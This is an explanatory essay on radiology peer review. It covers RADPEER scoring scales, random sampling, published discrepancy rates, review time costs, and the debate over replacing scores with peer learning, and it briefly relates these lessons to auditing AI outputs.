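# What radiology peer review reveals about auditing expert outputs at scale

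## How radiology peer review works

Radiology peer review is a form of quality control in which radiologists check a share of one another's finished work. Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and write a report of their interpretation for the doctor who ordered the scan. In the United States, peer review has usually been score-based, meaning that a colleague looks again at an earlier report and its images and gives the report a number for how far the two radiologists agree. The leading scheme of this kind is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for the specialty, started in 2002. RADPEER had collected about 41 million reviews by 2020 (Long, Metwalli and colleagues, *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*).

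Anyone who must check a large stream of expert work, including the output of AI systems, has too few known answers and too little reviewer time. Radiologists have faced both shortages for decades. Something similar to radiology peer review already exists for software, since the ACR's *Guidance on Evaluating Advanced Criteria* lists a documented "concordance/discordance review" as acceptable evidence that a site monitors its diagnostic AI.

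### Why agreement stands in for accuracy

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a radiology report as an opinion that the radiologist reaches by weighing evidence, though it can read like a statement of fact. The evidence consists of the images and the patient's symptoms, history and earlier scans. The same faint shadow in a lung may mean a healing infection in one patient and an early tumour in another.

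Judging whether such an opinion is right or wrong requires a reference standard, which is evidence treated as the truth about the case. It can be tissue examined under a microscope, the later course of the illness, or the verdict of an expert panel. Most reports are never checked against one. Surgeons do not take tissue from people whose scans look normal, so a report that wrongly calls a scan normal may go uncorrected for years, or permanently. Brady notes that pathology settles some cases but is not the usual basis for deciding that a radiologist erred. The reference standard can also be wrong. Studies of barium enemas, an X-ray examination of the bowel, used colonoscopy as the standard, but colonoscopy also misses some abnormalities.

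O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) piloted a review scheme in outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, they call comparison with the patient's eventual outcome the definitive test of quality. They explain that departments do not run this test on every case because the diagnosis may take a long time to emerge and tracing it takes more staff than anyone can afford. The profession instead measures consistency between radiologists, which O'Keeffe and colleagues call a surrogate.

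Radiology is well suited to using agreement between readers as a surrogate for accuracy, because digital archives let a second reader examine the same images as the first, even years later. A physician's hands-on examination of an abdomen leaves no comparable record. But agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Two radiologists may agree because both missed the same tumour, or they may disagree over a shadow that nobody will ever explain.

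### Discrepancy, error and negligence

Because proof is so scarce, it matters whether a disagreement is called a discrepancy or an error. A discrepancy is a difference between the original report and a reviewer's reading, and either may be right. Brady explains that "error" implies that a correct answer existed and that the radiologist should have reached it. A common working definition counts a reading as an error if it departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers, so even errors are often judged by agreement.

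Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that negligence depends on whether the doctor used the skill and care that a reasonable doctor would use, not on whether a reasonable doctor should have detected the abnormality. A diligent radiologist can therefore miss something that most colleagues would have found and still not be negligent. A peer review score records a discrepancy, but it doesn't establish whether a reasonable doctor should have detected the abnormality or whether the radiologist was negligent.

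Errors can also be perceptual or cognitive. In a perceptual error, the radiologist misses an abnormality that is visible on a second look. In a cognitive error, the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges it, for example by reporting a tumour as an old scar. Brady's review attributes 60–80% of errors to perception and 20–40% to cognition. Reviewers need to check the images as well as the report, because the text alone might reveal a weak inference but not a nodule that it leaves out.

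Kim and Mansfield, whose 2014 figures Brady reproduces, classified 1,269 errors from eight years of problem-case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist simply failed to report a visible abnormality. Another 22% were cases of "satisfaction of search", in which the radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking for others. Faulty reasoning accounted for 9%, missed abnormalities outside the area of interest for 7%, and uncritical reliance on the previous report for 6%. The sample includes only errors that someone caught and brought to a conference, so the percentages may not hold for all radiology errors.

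### Where RADPEER came from

In November 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err is Human*, which estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in the United States. It traced most of those errors to faulty systems and processes rather than to reckless individuals. In 2002 a patient safety task force at the American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced RADPEER, and an electronic version followed in 2005.

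Outside pressure also shaped the programme. In *Quality care and safety know no borders*, Borgstede and Wilcox (2007), writing from the ACR, say the public, payers, the government and the American Board of Radiology, which certifies radiologists, were among those who wanted documentation that radiologists work skilfully and safely. From the start, RADPEER only loosely matched the Institute of Medicine's diagnosis, because the Institute had put most of the blame on systems, while RADPEER sorts its scores by radiologist.

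A radiologist who reads a new scan often opens the patient's earlier one for comparison, and in doing so forms a view of the earlier report. Borgstede and Wilcox treat this as a peer review that has already happened, so RADPEER adds little work beyond recording a score. The programme spread quickly. Diagnostic Imaging's *The Future of Radiology Peer Review* (2014) reported more than 17,000 physicians in 1,100 groups, and Radiology Business reported 18,000 clinicians in 1,036 practices as of January 2019.

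### One review from start to finish

In an invented case, a man has a chest CT scan in March, and radiologist A reports the lungs as clear. In November he has another scan, which radiologist B in the same practice reads alongside the March images. B finds a 14 mm nodule in the right lung on the new scan. B then sees a nodule in the same spot on the March scan, about 6 mm across and half hidden against a blood vessel, that A's report does not mention.

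B puts the nodule in the November report, so the patient's doctor can act on it regardless of the peer review. The review concerns B's opinion of A's March report.

Whether B scores this report at all depends on how the practice picks its cases. Some practices leave the choice to the radiologist. Robert Pyatt, who chaired the ACR's RADPEER committee, told Diagnostic Imaging that reviewers should not look at a case before deciding whether to review it, and that some practices simply take the first two after lunch. Elsewhere software chooses. In the Edmonton pilot, as O'Keeffe and colleagues describe it, the program picked a case at random from those a radiologist was reading. It then ran a few checks:

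- an earlier scan of the same type and body area existed, in most cases more than four days old;
- somebody other than the reviewer had reported it;
- the reviewer had not yet met a daily target of four to ten reviews;
- the original radiologist had not reached a monthly ceiling of 100 reviews for that type of scan.

The reviewer could score the old report immediately, after dictating the new one, or later. Reviewers completed 1,705 of the 2,241 reviews the software assigned, and they finished 94% of those 1,705 within 15 minutes of assignment.

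Both ways of picking cases leave out patients who never come back for a second scan, however wrong their first report was.

B now enters a score. According to the ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, the record sent to the ACR must contain codes for the practice, the reviewer and the original radiologist, the type of scan, and the score. The body region, a comment and the reason for the discrepancy (perception, interpretation or communication) are optional. The record has no field for the patient's eventual diagnosis, so a biopsy result in December could be recorded only in the comments.

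The practice submits low scores directly to the ACR in a batch. It holds more serious ones until the department's chair or a committee has looked at them, and the ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions* allow the committee to change a score before it is submitted. The ACR then pools the data so that a practice can compare each of its radiologists, by type of scan, with the rest of the group and with all participants nationally.

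None of this is blinded review, in which the reviewer does not know the original report, its author or the later outcome. B has read A's report and knows that the nodule grew. Such knowledge tends to make a finding look more obvious than it was (hindsight bias).

### The two scales

RADPEER began with four scores. By 2013 the ACR had added a letter for each discrepancy, "a" if it is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to. In 2016 the ACR reduced the four scores to three and kept the letters.

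| Original score | Meaning | Score since 2016 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees with the report | 1 | Reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | Miss of a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make | 2a or 2b | Understandable miss |
| 3 | Miss of a diagnosis that radiologists should usually make | 3a or 3b | Miss of a diagnosis that radiologists should make most of the time |
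| 4 | Miss of a diagnosis that radiologists should almost always make | none | |

Suppose B thinks that most colleagues would have missed a 6 mm nodule against a vessel. A's report then gets a 2 on both the original and current scales, but the current scale also requires B to choose a letter. A nodule that more than doubles in diameter in eight months may well be a cancer, so the score is 2b. The ACR's own scoring examples give the same score to a subtle or early lung cancer that is visible on a chest CT only in retrospect. If B instead thinks that most radiologists would have reported the nodule, the score is 3 on the original scale and 3b on the current one. The images are the same in both cases. The score changes because of B's estimate of what other radiologists would have seen, and nothing in the procedure measures what they would have seen.

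A one-point difference in score can change how a study counts a case. O'Keeffe and colleagues, who used a version of the four-point scale with an extra score of 0 for praise, grouped scores of 0 to 2 as "concordant" and scores of 3 and 4 as "clinically significant". Under that grouping, A's missed nodule, which scored 2, would count as concordant. Meanwhile, the pilot's clinically significant discrepancies included a radiologist's failure to mention a horseshoe kidney on a bone scan, although this variant, in which the two kidneys are joined, is often harmless. The numbers measure how avoidable a miss was, and the letters were added to account for harm. "Significant" therefore has a different meaning in studies that predate or ignore the letters than in studies that rely on them.

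### How much gets checked, and who requires it

Practices check a small share of their output. Pyatt told Diagnostic Imaging that his Pennsylvania practice tried to sample 1 to 2 percent of its volume. Michael Bruno of Hershey Medical Center put the average at 5 percent, or about six reviews a day for a radiologist who reads 100 to 200 cases. The RADPEER committee said the average physician did three to four reviews a day. Reviewers give a score of 1 to well over 90 percent of the reports they check.

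The ACR sets no minimum and leaves any target to the practice, according to its *RADPEER* support page, which also says that a facility may use another product or build its own. However, a facility must take part in a quality assurance programme for its physicians to get or renew ACR accreditation, and until 2021 score-based peer review was the only kind that qualified, according to ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*. By 2011 many payers, including Medicare, required imaging providers to hold accreditation, according to Imaging Technology News' *National Radiology Quality Assurance Service Launched* (2011).

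The ACR's current accreditation rules let a facility choose between score-based peer review and peer learning. Score-based review requires double reading, in which two physicians interpret the same study. The facility must allow for random selection of studies on a regular schedule, cover the range of each physician's actual work, grade the findings, and keep statistics for each physician by type of scan. It also needs a written procedure for acting on significant discrepancies. In peer learning, radiologists submit instructive cases and discuss them as a group, without scoring them. The rules call for cases from routine work, conferences and event reports rather than a random draw, and the facility must keep the material out of individual performance evaluations.

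Hospitals have a second reason to keep records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) requires a hospital's medical staff to appraise its members periodically. Hospitals also grant each doctor privileges, which are permissions to do particular kinds of work there. *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires a hospital to review performance data on each of these doctors at least once every 12 months and use it to continue, limit or revoke their privileges.

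Peer review scores are a convenient way for a radiology department to supply such data, because few other numbers measure how well a radiologist reads scans. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that inspectors in 2025 often found problems with evaluations that used length of stay, readmissions and completed paperwork but nothing specific to specialties such as radiology. The Joint Commission kept the evaluation requirement when it rewrote its hospital standards for 2026, cutting the total number of requirements from 1,551 to 774.

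Neither the Joint Commission nor the federal agency that runs Medicare requires the data to be scores, according to the ACR's *Accreditations for Peer learning New Pathway*. Practices got into the habit of scoring anyway. In a survey reported by Radiology Business, 92% of practices named accreditation requirements as a reason for using RADPEER, and 76% named patient safety and quality. The ACR has since announced a replacement, RADPEER QI, for summer 2026. Its *RADPEER* product page describes RADPEER QI as a single program that keeps the scoring workflow and adds case conferences and peer learning.

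## The case for scoring a random sample

Supporters of score-based peer review include radiologists who have built review into their reading software, the ACR's RADPEER committees, and the bodies that set rules for hospital credentials. Their main argument is that a department must count both the errors and the reports checked for them to know how often its radiologists err, and that a file of complaints gives only the number of errors.

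Suppose referring doctors complain about twelve of radiologist A's reports in a year and four of radiologist B's. A may be the worse reader, but A may instead have read three times as many scans, or work with surgeons who compare every report with what they find in surgery. Now suppose colleagues review 500 randomly chosen reports by each radiologist and record significant discrepancies in five of A's and four of B's. The rates are 1.0% and 0.8%, which give the department little reason to think A is worse.

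### Covering work that nobody has questioned

Robert Pyatt of the RADPEER committee told Diagnostic Imaging that random sampling is the least biased way to choose cases. Reviewers who see the cases before choosing may pass over a long or awkward one, and the resulting rate describes only the cases they were willing to score. O’Keeffe and colleagues make this criticism of RADPEER itself. The programme assumes that radiologists will score every earlier scan they open, but busy radiologists skip some, probably the most complex ones. In the Edmonton pilot, software chose the cases instead.

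A random sample also includes reports that have drawn no complaint. This matters because most radiology errors are omissions, and a doctor who reads that a scan is clear has no reason to object. In the Edmonton pilot, 10 of the 12 discrepancies were findings that the first radiologist had left out, including an old spinal fracture, gallstones, a small cyst in the pancreas and poor blood supply to part of the heart muscle. Pyatt would still supplement the random sample with cases that other specialists bring to the department's attention.

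Hospitals need the same breadth of coverage when they decide which doctors may keep their privileges. *Focused Professional Performance Evaluation of a Radiologist* divides the required evaluation into two stages. The first screens every doctor, typically every eight months. The second is a closer evaluation of doctors whose screening raised a concern, new appointees, and doctors who want privileges for a new procedure. Complaints are a poor basis for screening because many doctors will have none.

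Scores also let a department follow one radiologist over time. *The Nuances of Peer Review in Radiology*, published by the software vendor Synthesis Health and written by someone with forty years' experience of peer review programmes, recommends reviewing randomly selected examinations and assigning a linear numerical grade. A department can track this grade much as a university tracks a grade point average.

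### The published rates

O'Keeffe and colleagues compared their pilot with six earlier series: Siegle (1998), Borgstede (2004), Soffa (2004), Jackson (2009), Swanson (2012) and Bender (2012). The table uses the original four-point scale, on which a 2 means an understandable miss and a 3 or 4 means missing a diagnosis that radiologists should usually or almost always make.

| Series | Setting or source | Score 2 | Any discrepancy (2–4) | Score 3 or 4 |
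|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegle, 1998 | Group of community hospitals | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Borgstede, 2004 | RADPEER pilot at several facilities | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Soffa, 2004 | 6,703 examinations, 26 radiologists | not given | 3.5% | not given |
| Jackson, 2009 | White paper on RADPEER scoring | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Swanson, 2012 | Children's hospital | 3.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Bender, 2012 | Quality assurance database | not given | 3.5% | not given |
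| O’Keeffe, 2013 | Outpatient clinics, no CT or MRI | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Overall discrepancy rates run from 0.7% to 4.4%, and the six earlier ones all lie between 2.9% and 4.4%. Rates for scores of 3 or 4 vary much more, from 0.2% to 3.0%, but the range narrows to 0.2% to 0.8% without Siegle's series, which predates RADPEER by four years.

In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, Bender, Linnau and colleagues (2012) asked 21 specialists to score 25 cases already known to be discrepant. Their 3.5% figure therefore cannot be the discrepancy rate among those cases, and presumably describes the database from which the cases came.

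Some of the variation comes from the kind of work under review. O'Keeffe and colleagues, drawing on Borgstede's study, report that scores of 2 were more common for CT and MRI than for mammograms, ultrasound and plain X-rays. They were also more common in academic institutions than in community practices, by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and disagreement fell by about half a point for every ten additional radiologists in a practice. Within one institution, individuals' rates of score 2 ranged from 0% to 7.3%.

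RADPEER allows for part of this by comparing radiologists on the same type of scan. The acceptable rate is less clear. Pyatt told Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists miss significant findings 1% to 4% of the time, so a doctor who misses 1% on MRI is in the normal range and one who misses 10% has a problem. But his range resembles the published rates for any discrepancy. Apart from Siegle's, every published rate for scores of 3 or 4 is below 1%, so a department that applied Pyatt's range to those scores could pass a radiologist with several times the usual rate. O'Keeffe and colleagues found no objective benchmark for acceptable disagreement in clinical practice.

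### The two Alberta studies

The Edmonton pilot ran from September 2009 to March 2010 in a partnership of about 80 radiologists. Ten of them reviewed cases, and 57 wrote most of the original reports. The software drew cases from X-rays, mammograms, ultrasound, nuclear medicine and fluoroscopy (moving X-ray images), which made up 89.1% of the clinics' caseload. The pilot left out CT and MRI because hospitals did most of those scans in the region.

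The reviewers agreed with 1,690 of the 1,705 reports and praised three more. They gave two reports a score of 2, nine a score of 3 and one a score of 4. The rate of scores of 3 or 4 was 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of true rates compatible with the sample) of 0.3% to 1.1%. Nuclear medicine had three discrepancies in 222 reviews, and mammography had none in 385. These counts are too small to rank the types of scan.

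Any radiologist whose report received a 2 or worse had to look at the case again and could ask for another opinion, but none asked for one. A quality assurance committee examined all ten cases with a score of 3 or 4 and judged every one to be an error. This is some evidence that reviewers weren't flagging correct reports, although the committee belonged to the same practice. The committee did not re-examine the 1,690 reports that reviewers had passed, so its verdicts can't be used to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed.

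The practice then made review compulsory in its clinics. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Siminoski and Davis, 2016) reported 29,044 reviews involving 66 radiologists. Reviewers recorded a discrepancy in 0.69% of cases, or about 200 reports, and gave a score of 3 or 4 in 0.42%, or about 122. The larger sample narrowed the confidence interval for scores of 3 or 4 to 0.35–0.50%. Missed diagnoses were again the main source of disagreement, at 75.2%.

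Both studies asked the radiologists for their opinions in anonymous surveys.

| Survey result | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review was worthwhile | 88% | 94% |
| Scores were appropriate | 79% | 90% |
| Feedback was appropriate (first study) or valuable (second) | 65% | 78% |

In the first survey, 26% also said that a review had prompted them to read the literature or attend a course. The online collection of significant discrepancies was valuable to 67%, while another 28% had never opened it. These answers are good evidence that radiologists will accept scoring when software makes it easy, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the respondents were judging a scheme in which reviewers agreed with their reports about 99% of the time. Todd Davis, an author of both papers, developed the review software and was working for the company that made it when the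 first paper was published.

### How long a review takes

The ACR presents RADPEER as a small burden because scoring requires "no additional interpretive work". Pyatt put the fee at around $100 per physician a year. For a radiologist who does three or four reviews each working day, that is well under a dollar per review, so the main expense is the radiologist's time.

In *Time Requirement and Feasibility of a Systematic Quality Peer Review of Reporting* (2020), Maurer, Brönnimann and colleagues measured how long peer review took at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. They randomly selected 30 examinations of each of five types. Three radiologists, one with 14 years of experience and two with five, each independently compared all 150 reports with the images and scored them on RADPEER's current three-point scale, for a total of 450 reviews.

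Reviews took 60.4 seconds on average and ranged from 5 seconds to just over 4 minutes. Mammograms averaged 20.3 seconds, plain X-rays 36.3, abdominal MRI 77.0, chest CT 78.9 and abdominal CT 89.6. Reviews that ended in agreement (a score of 1) averaged 54.9 seconds, compared with 105.3 for disagreements scored 2 and 144.2 for those scored 3.

Maurer and colleagues then applied the times to the hospital's 2018 workload of about 103,000 examinations of these five types. Reviewing all of them would take about 1,220 hours, which they equate to half the work of a full-time radiologist. They consider that unrealistic. A 1% sample would take 12.2 hours a year, a 5% sample 61.1 hours and a 10% sample 122.2 hours, and they consider even the 10% sample reasonable. The totals are fairly low because more than four-fifths of the examinations were plain X-rays, so a department that mainly reads CT and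 MRI would need more time to review the same percentage.

The study may understate the burden of reviews in daily practice. Staff had loaded the images in advance, and the reviewers had no other scans waiting. Maurer and colleagues expect reviews during routine reading to take longer, and warn that the interruptions could tire radiologists and make their next reports worse. But reviews could also take less time if, as the ACR argues, a radiologist who has already studied the old images for comparison has done part of the review. The Bern study did not time reviews under those conditions.

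### The cost of one significant finding

The average number of reviews needed to find one significant discrepancy is 1 divided by the discrepancy rate. O'Keeffe and colleagues take a range of 0.2% to 0.8% from the published series and conclude that finding one important disagreement requires 125 to 200 reviews. The lower figure is correct (1 ÷ 0.008 = 125), but the upper one should be 500 (1 ÷ 0.002 = 500). A figure of 200 corresponds to a rate of 0.5%.

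Combining these rates with Bern's average of 60.4 seconds gives a rough cost in time:

| Rate of scores 3 or 4 | Reviews per finding | Reviewer time per finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Borgstede) | 125 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.6% (first Alberta study, 10 in 1,705) | 171 | 2.9 hours |
| 0.42% (second Alberta study) | 238 | 4.0 hours |
| 0.2% (Swanson) | 500 | 8.4 hours |

A radiologist who does four reviews a day would make one such finding every 31 to 125 working days, or roughly every six weeks to six months. The hours exclude committee meetings and any time the original radiologist spends revisiting the case. The table also counts all findings equally. In the first Alberta study, the poor blood supply to the heart and a harmless-looking, stable calcified spot in a shoulder blade both received scores of 3 or 4. Finding a miss that could have hurt a patient would therefore take more reviews than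 the table shows.

O'Keeffe and colleagues ask whether the educational benefit of peer review justifies the disruption, expense and possible legal exposure. They call for studies of what it costs and whether it improves later performance. But supporters also want the sample to provide a disagreement rate, and a department couldn't calculate that rate if it stopped recording the reviews that end in agreement.

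Agreements also have a public use. O'Keeffe and colleagues argue that widespread review could show the public and governments that radiologists are committed to high standards. Maurer and colleagues add that hospitals usually hold certificates for their processes, but patients may also want to know that somebody checks what the reports say. They suggest that hospitals could mention these checks in their advertising.

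### Good work or weak detection

Whether a low reported error rate should reassure the public depends on the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of real errors they flag. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the reported rate equals the true error rate multiplied by their sensitivity. A reported rate of 0.6% could therefore come from a true rate of 0.6% and reviewers who catch every error, or from a true rate of 3% and reviewers who catch one in five. Random selection makes the sample representative, but it does not measure the reviewers' sensitivity.

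O'Keeffe and colleagues acknowledge that blinded studies have found disagreement of 30% or more, and that some critics attribute the low scores in peer review to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. They offer two other explanations for the gap. Research studies include more abnormal scans, so there is more to miss, and their readers record a wider range of findings than a routine report would. It is hard to choose between the explanations. In mammography, for example, 385 reviews found no discrepancies, which may reflect standardised reporting or the fact that most screening mammograms have nothing on them to miss.

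The Bern reviewers gave scores of 2 or 3 at very different rates, though they worked from the same images and reports. Together they gave these scores in 8.9% of reviews, about twice the usual published rate. The most experienced reviewer did so in 3.3% of cases and never gave a 3, while the other two each did so in 11.7%. Maurer and colleagues suggest that less experienced radiologists may disagree more readily to be on the safe side. Later evidence supported only some of the reviewers' concerns. A biopsy confirmed a small bladder cancer in one patient whose report had received a 3, but follow-up did not confirm a suspected infection around the lung in a patient whose report had received a 2. A department using only the most experienced reviewer would have reported a rate in line with the published series, but with either of the others it would have reported a rate more than three times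 as high for the same work.

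## The case for replacing scores with shared learning from errors

A group of American radiologists, including David Larson, Lane Donnelly, Jonathan Kruskal and Jennifer Broder, wants to replace scoring with peer learning, partly because of inconsistency like that among the Bern reviewers.

Advocates of peer learning started from *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care*, which the Institute of Medicine published in 2015. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) summarises its message as a shift from blame to education. Larson, Donnelly, Kruskal and three colleagues responded to the report in 2017 by proposing peer learning. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues followed in 2018 with a practical guide, *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*.

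### Judging and coaching

According to Donnelly and colleagues, people use "peer review" to mean both radiologists judging their colleagues to find the poor performers and radiologists coaching one another. Both jobs matter, but when one process does both, the coaching tends to suffer because it depends on trust, which the judging undermines.

Suppose radiologist B has to score the March case in which radiologist A missed a 6 mm lung nodule. If the hospital uses that score when deciding whether to renew A's privileges, A has a reason to argue for a 2 instead of a 3, and B has a reason to give a 1 to avoid an argument. Neither has much reason to bring the case to a meeting.

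At the authors' hospitals, arguments about the score often took over conferences and committee meetings, leaving little time to discuss how the error happened or how to prevent another. The argument over A's score would be about how many other radiologists would have seen the nodule, and settling it would not help A find the next nodule.

Donnelly and colleagues also object that the numbers give a false impression of accuracy. A rate of 0.8%, for example, depends on reviewers' guesses and on what they choose to report.

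The argument is plausible, but much of it rests on experience at four practices, and the authors acknowledge that their article has no numerical data. They cite Matthew Syed's popular book *Black Box Thinking* for the claim that organisations which embrace error outperform those that don't. Survey evidence suggests that many radiologists see little value in scoring. In one survey cited by Torres, Costa and colleagues (2022) in *CAR Peer Learning Guide*, only 246 of 1,240 radiologists (19.8%) said peer review had changed how they practised. But in Alberta, around nine in ten considered their software-based scheme worthwhile, so some of the dissatisfaction may come from how departments run scoring.

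In January 2020 the ACR, which runs RADPEER, sponsored a one-day summit on peer learning at Harvard Medical School. The summit report, *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020), concluded that after nearly 20 years nobody had shown that score-based peer review meaningfully affects radiologists' performance or validly measures it. That is a serious failing in a programme of this size. Scoring may still have an effect that nobody has demonstrated, but both it and peer learning should be held to the same standard of evidence.

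### How a peer learning programme works

While reading the November scan, B notices the nodule that was missed in March and submits the March case. B labels it a "learning opportunity" and may add a cause, such as perception, interpretation or communication. The other main label is "great call", for a correct finding that another radiologist could easily have missed. The labels don't include a severity score. Other cases come from referring doctors, pathology results, clinical conferences, complaints and incident reports.

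**Private feedback.** A must hear about the case to learn from it. Some software messages A immediately. Otherwise, B or the programme's leader speaks to A in person. Lee and colleagues describe the old scoring scheme at Einstein Healthcare Network in Philadelphia, under which A would have heard only at the end of a review period, and only if a three-person committee agreed with B.

The leader or a committee picks conference cases that are clinically important or likely to recur, and removes the names. A's nodule might be shown with several others that lay against blood vessels. Donnelly and colleagues recommend using slides rather than the live image archive, to protect confidentiality. Their hospitals hold conferences monthly or every other month. Einstein holds them quarterly, with eight to ten cases per subspecialty, and they often run past the scheduled hour.

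Some errors have causes that no radiologist can fix alone, such as a poor scanning protocol or a missing patient history. The department assigns each of these problems to someone who follows it until it is fixed. For example, after radiologists miss several nodules, the department might change its process by adding a set of images on which nodules stand out from vessels.

**Evaluation of individuals.** The hospital must still evaluate A, and Donnelly and colleagues suggest giving the hospital participation figures, such as the share of conferences A attended, while keeping the error rate out of A's file. Attendance shows that A is engaged, but it is no evidence that A reads scans well.

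Suspected poor performers go through a separate process. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes one at Stanford's children's hospital, which extended the radiologists' model to all specialties. Twelve committees review cases for lessons without attributing them to individuals. If a case raises doubts about one doctor's competence, that concern goes to a temporary panel of senior staff and experts in the doctor's field. The panel meets at least three times, to study the concern, hear from the doctor and decide what to do.

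The learning committees reviewed an average of 207 cases a year, compared with two to four competence reviews and about seven reviews of behaviour. Sandborg and colleagues calculate that individual concerns made up 0.5% of the total, but these figures give about 10 out of 217, or 4.6%.

The separation at Stanford is also incomplete. The heads of the learning committees can refer a doctor to the panel, and most panel members come from those committees or the body that oversees them. A doctor who submits a case therefore can't be sure it won't lead to a competence review. Committee participants rated the new process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive, but the survey did not separately sample the doctors under review.

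### Results from departments that switched

*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) compares the two schemes in one radiology department and provides the most detailed before-and-after figures.

| Measure | Score-based peer review | Peer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists taking part per month | 5.0 | 35.2 |
| Cases submitted per month | 3.0 discrepancies | 36.0 learning opportunities |
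| Distributions of cases to radiologists per month | 18 | 352 |
| Continuing education credits earned per month | 7.7 | 50.6 |
| Improvement projects in the study period | 5 | 61 |

All five increases were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Each case also reached about ten radiologists instead of six. The department was discussing far more cases and starting more projects. But the two figures for cases submitted measure different things, because a learning opportunity need not be a discrepancy.

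The same problem affects the result from Einstein, where Lee and colleagues counted 5 significant discrepancies in the last year of scoring and 416 submissions in the first year of peer learning. The increase does not mean that radiologists made or found 80 times as many serious errors, because the two totals count different things. Of the 416 submissions, 146 were great calls, not errors. The other 270 included cases of any importance, while the earlier 5 had to be clinically significant or misses that radiologists should usually avoid.

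All 22 participating radiologists answered a survey afterwards. Seventeen said peer learning gave them more opportunity to learn, and 16 said it contributed more to their development. Nine found the old system easier to use.

*Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022) reported that error detection in an emergency radiology division was better under peer learning than under peer review, and that every participant preferred peer learning. Colleagues found more of one another's errors, but this does not mean that they made fewer.

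### Does it make radiologists more accurate?

To show that peer learning reduces errors, a department would have to measure its error rate the same way before and after the switch, ideally alongside a similar department that kept scoring. None of these studies reports such a comparison. Torres and colleagues expect good case selection to improve a department's accuracy, but the favourable results they cite are about engagement, opportunities to learn and radiologists' opinions.

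The evidence for feedback is better in other parts of medicine. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, in *Audit and feedback* (2025), reviewed 292 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. In these trials, clinicians received measurements of their own performance over a period. The main outcome was the share of occasions on which clinicians did what they were supposed to.

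Among 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6. In a pooled analysis that gave larger studies more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. With an improvement of that size, clinicians who followed a guideline 60% of the time would follow it about 66% of the time. Ivers and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

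Radiology is unlikely to see the same gain. Nearly half of the trials targeted prescribing, and about a third targeted test ordering. Doctors who learn that they prescribe too many antibiotics can decide to prescribe fewer, but radiologists can't simply decide to see the next nodule after overlooking one, although they may learn to check more carefully beside blood vessels. Feedback also had larger effects where initial performance was worse, and most radiology reports are already right.

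The review also partly supports both sides of the dispute over scoring. Feedback worked better when it came from a respected colleague whom the recipient knew, involved discussion, and included a plan for improvement, all of which peer learning can offer. But feedback also worked better when it used data on the individual rather than the team, and when it compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark. A programme that does not calculate individual rates loses both advantages. The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect because it comes mostly from comparisons across different trials.

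The Cochrane review is good evidence that measuring performance and then giving feedback can change practice. But peer learning need not measure anyone's performance, and the review does not show whether discussing selected cases would change practice without measurement.

### The missing denominator

Supporters of scoring object that a department can't tell whether its errors are rising or falling if it doesn't count the reports it checks. The number of submissions depends on how many errors radiologists make, how many of those errors their colleagues notice, and how often the colleagues submit the ones they notice.

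Suppose a department produces 100,000 reports a year and 2% contain an error. Colleagues notice a tenth of the 2,000 errors and submit a fifth of those, or 40 cases. The next year the error rate rises to 3%. Colleagues still notice a tenth, now 300 errors, but they are busier and submit only a tenth of those, or 30 cases. Submissions fall by a quarter even though errors rise by half.

A rise in submissions could mean that radiologists feel safer sharing mistakes, or that they are reading images less accurately. Donnelly and colleagues favor the first explanation for the growing number of cases at their hospitals. They may well be right, but the increase alone can't confirm it.

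Radiologists who run learning meetings have recognised the problem. Bhavna Batohi, who presented an audit of the 2014 discrepancy meetings at King's College in London, said the cases were prone to selection bias and did not represent the everyday error rate (AuntMinnieEurope, *Wrist fractures come out top in audit of MSK errors*). Lee and colleagues also call the lack of quantitative data a weakness of peer learning.

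The gap matters most for the separate process that deals with poor performers. Donnelly and colleagues list complaints, colleagues' concerns and an excessive number of misses among the reasons to open an investigation. But a department that keeps no individual rates has no good way to tell that a radiologist's misses are excessive, so it must wait for somebody to complain or become worried.

They reply that the rates from scoring are too inaccurate, too hard to reproduce and too affected by under-reporting to be used for judging anyone. At Einstein, five significant discrepancies in a year among about 25 radiologists could not have separated good readers from bad ones, and Lee and colleagues say the exercise mainly documented compliance. Such a department loses little by giving up its scores. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*,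 accept that reliable error rates are hard to obtain, but still see them as well suited to tracking a radiologist over time and generating feedback. The weakness of the current rates could equally be a reason to collect better ones.

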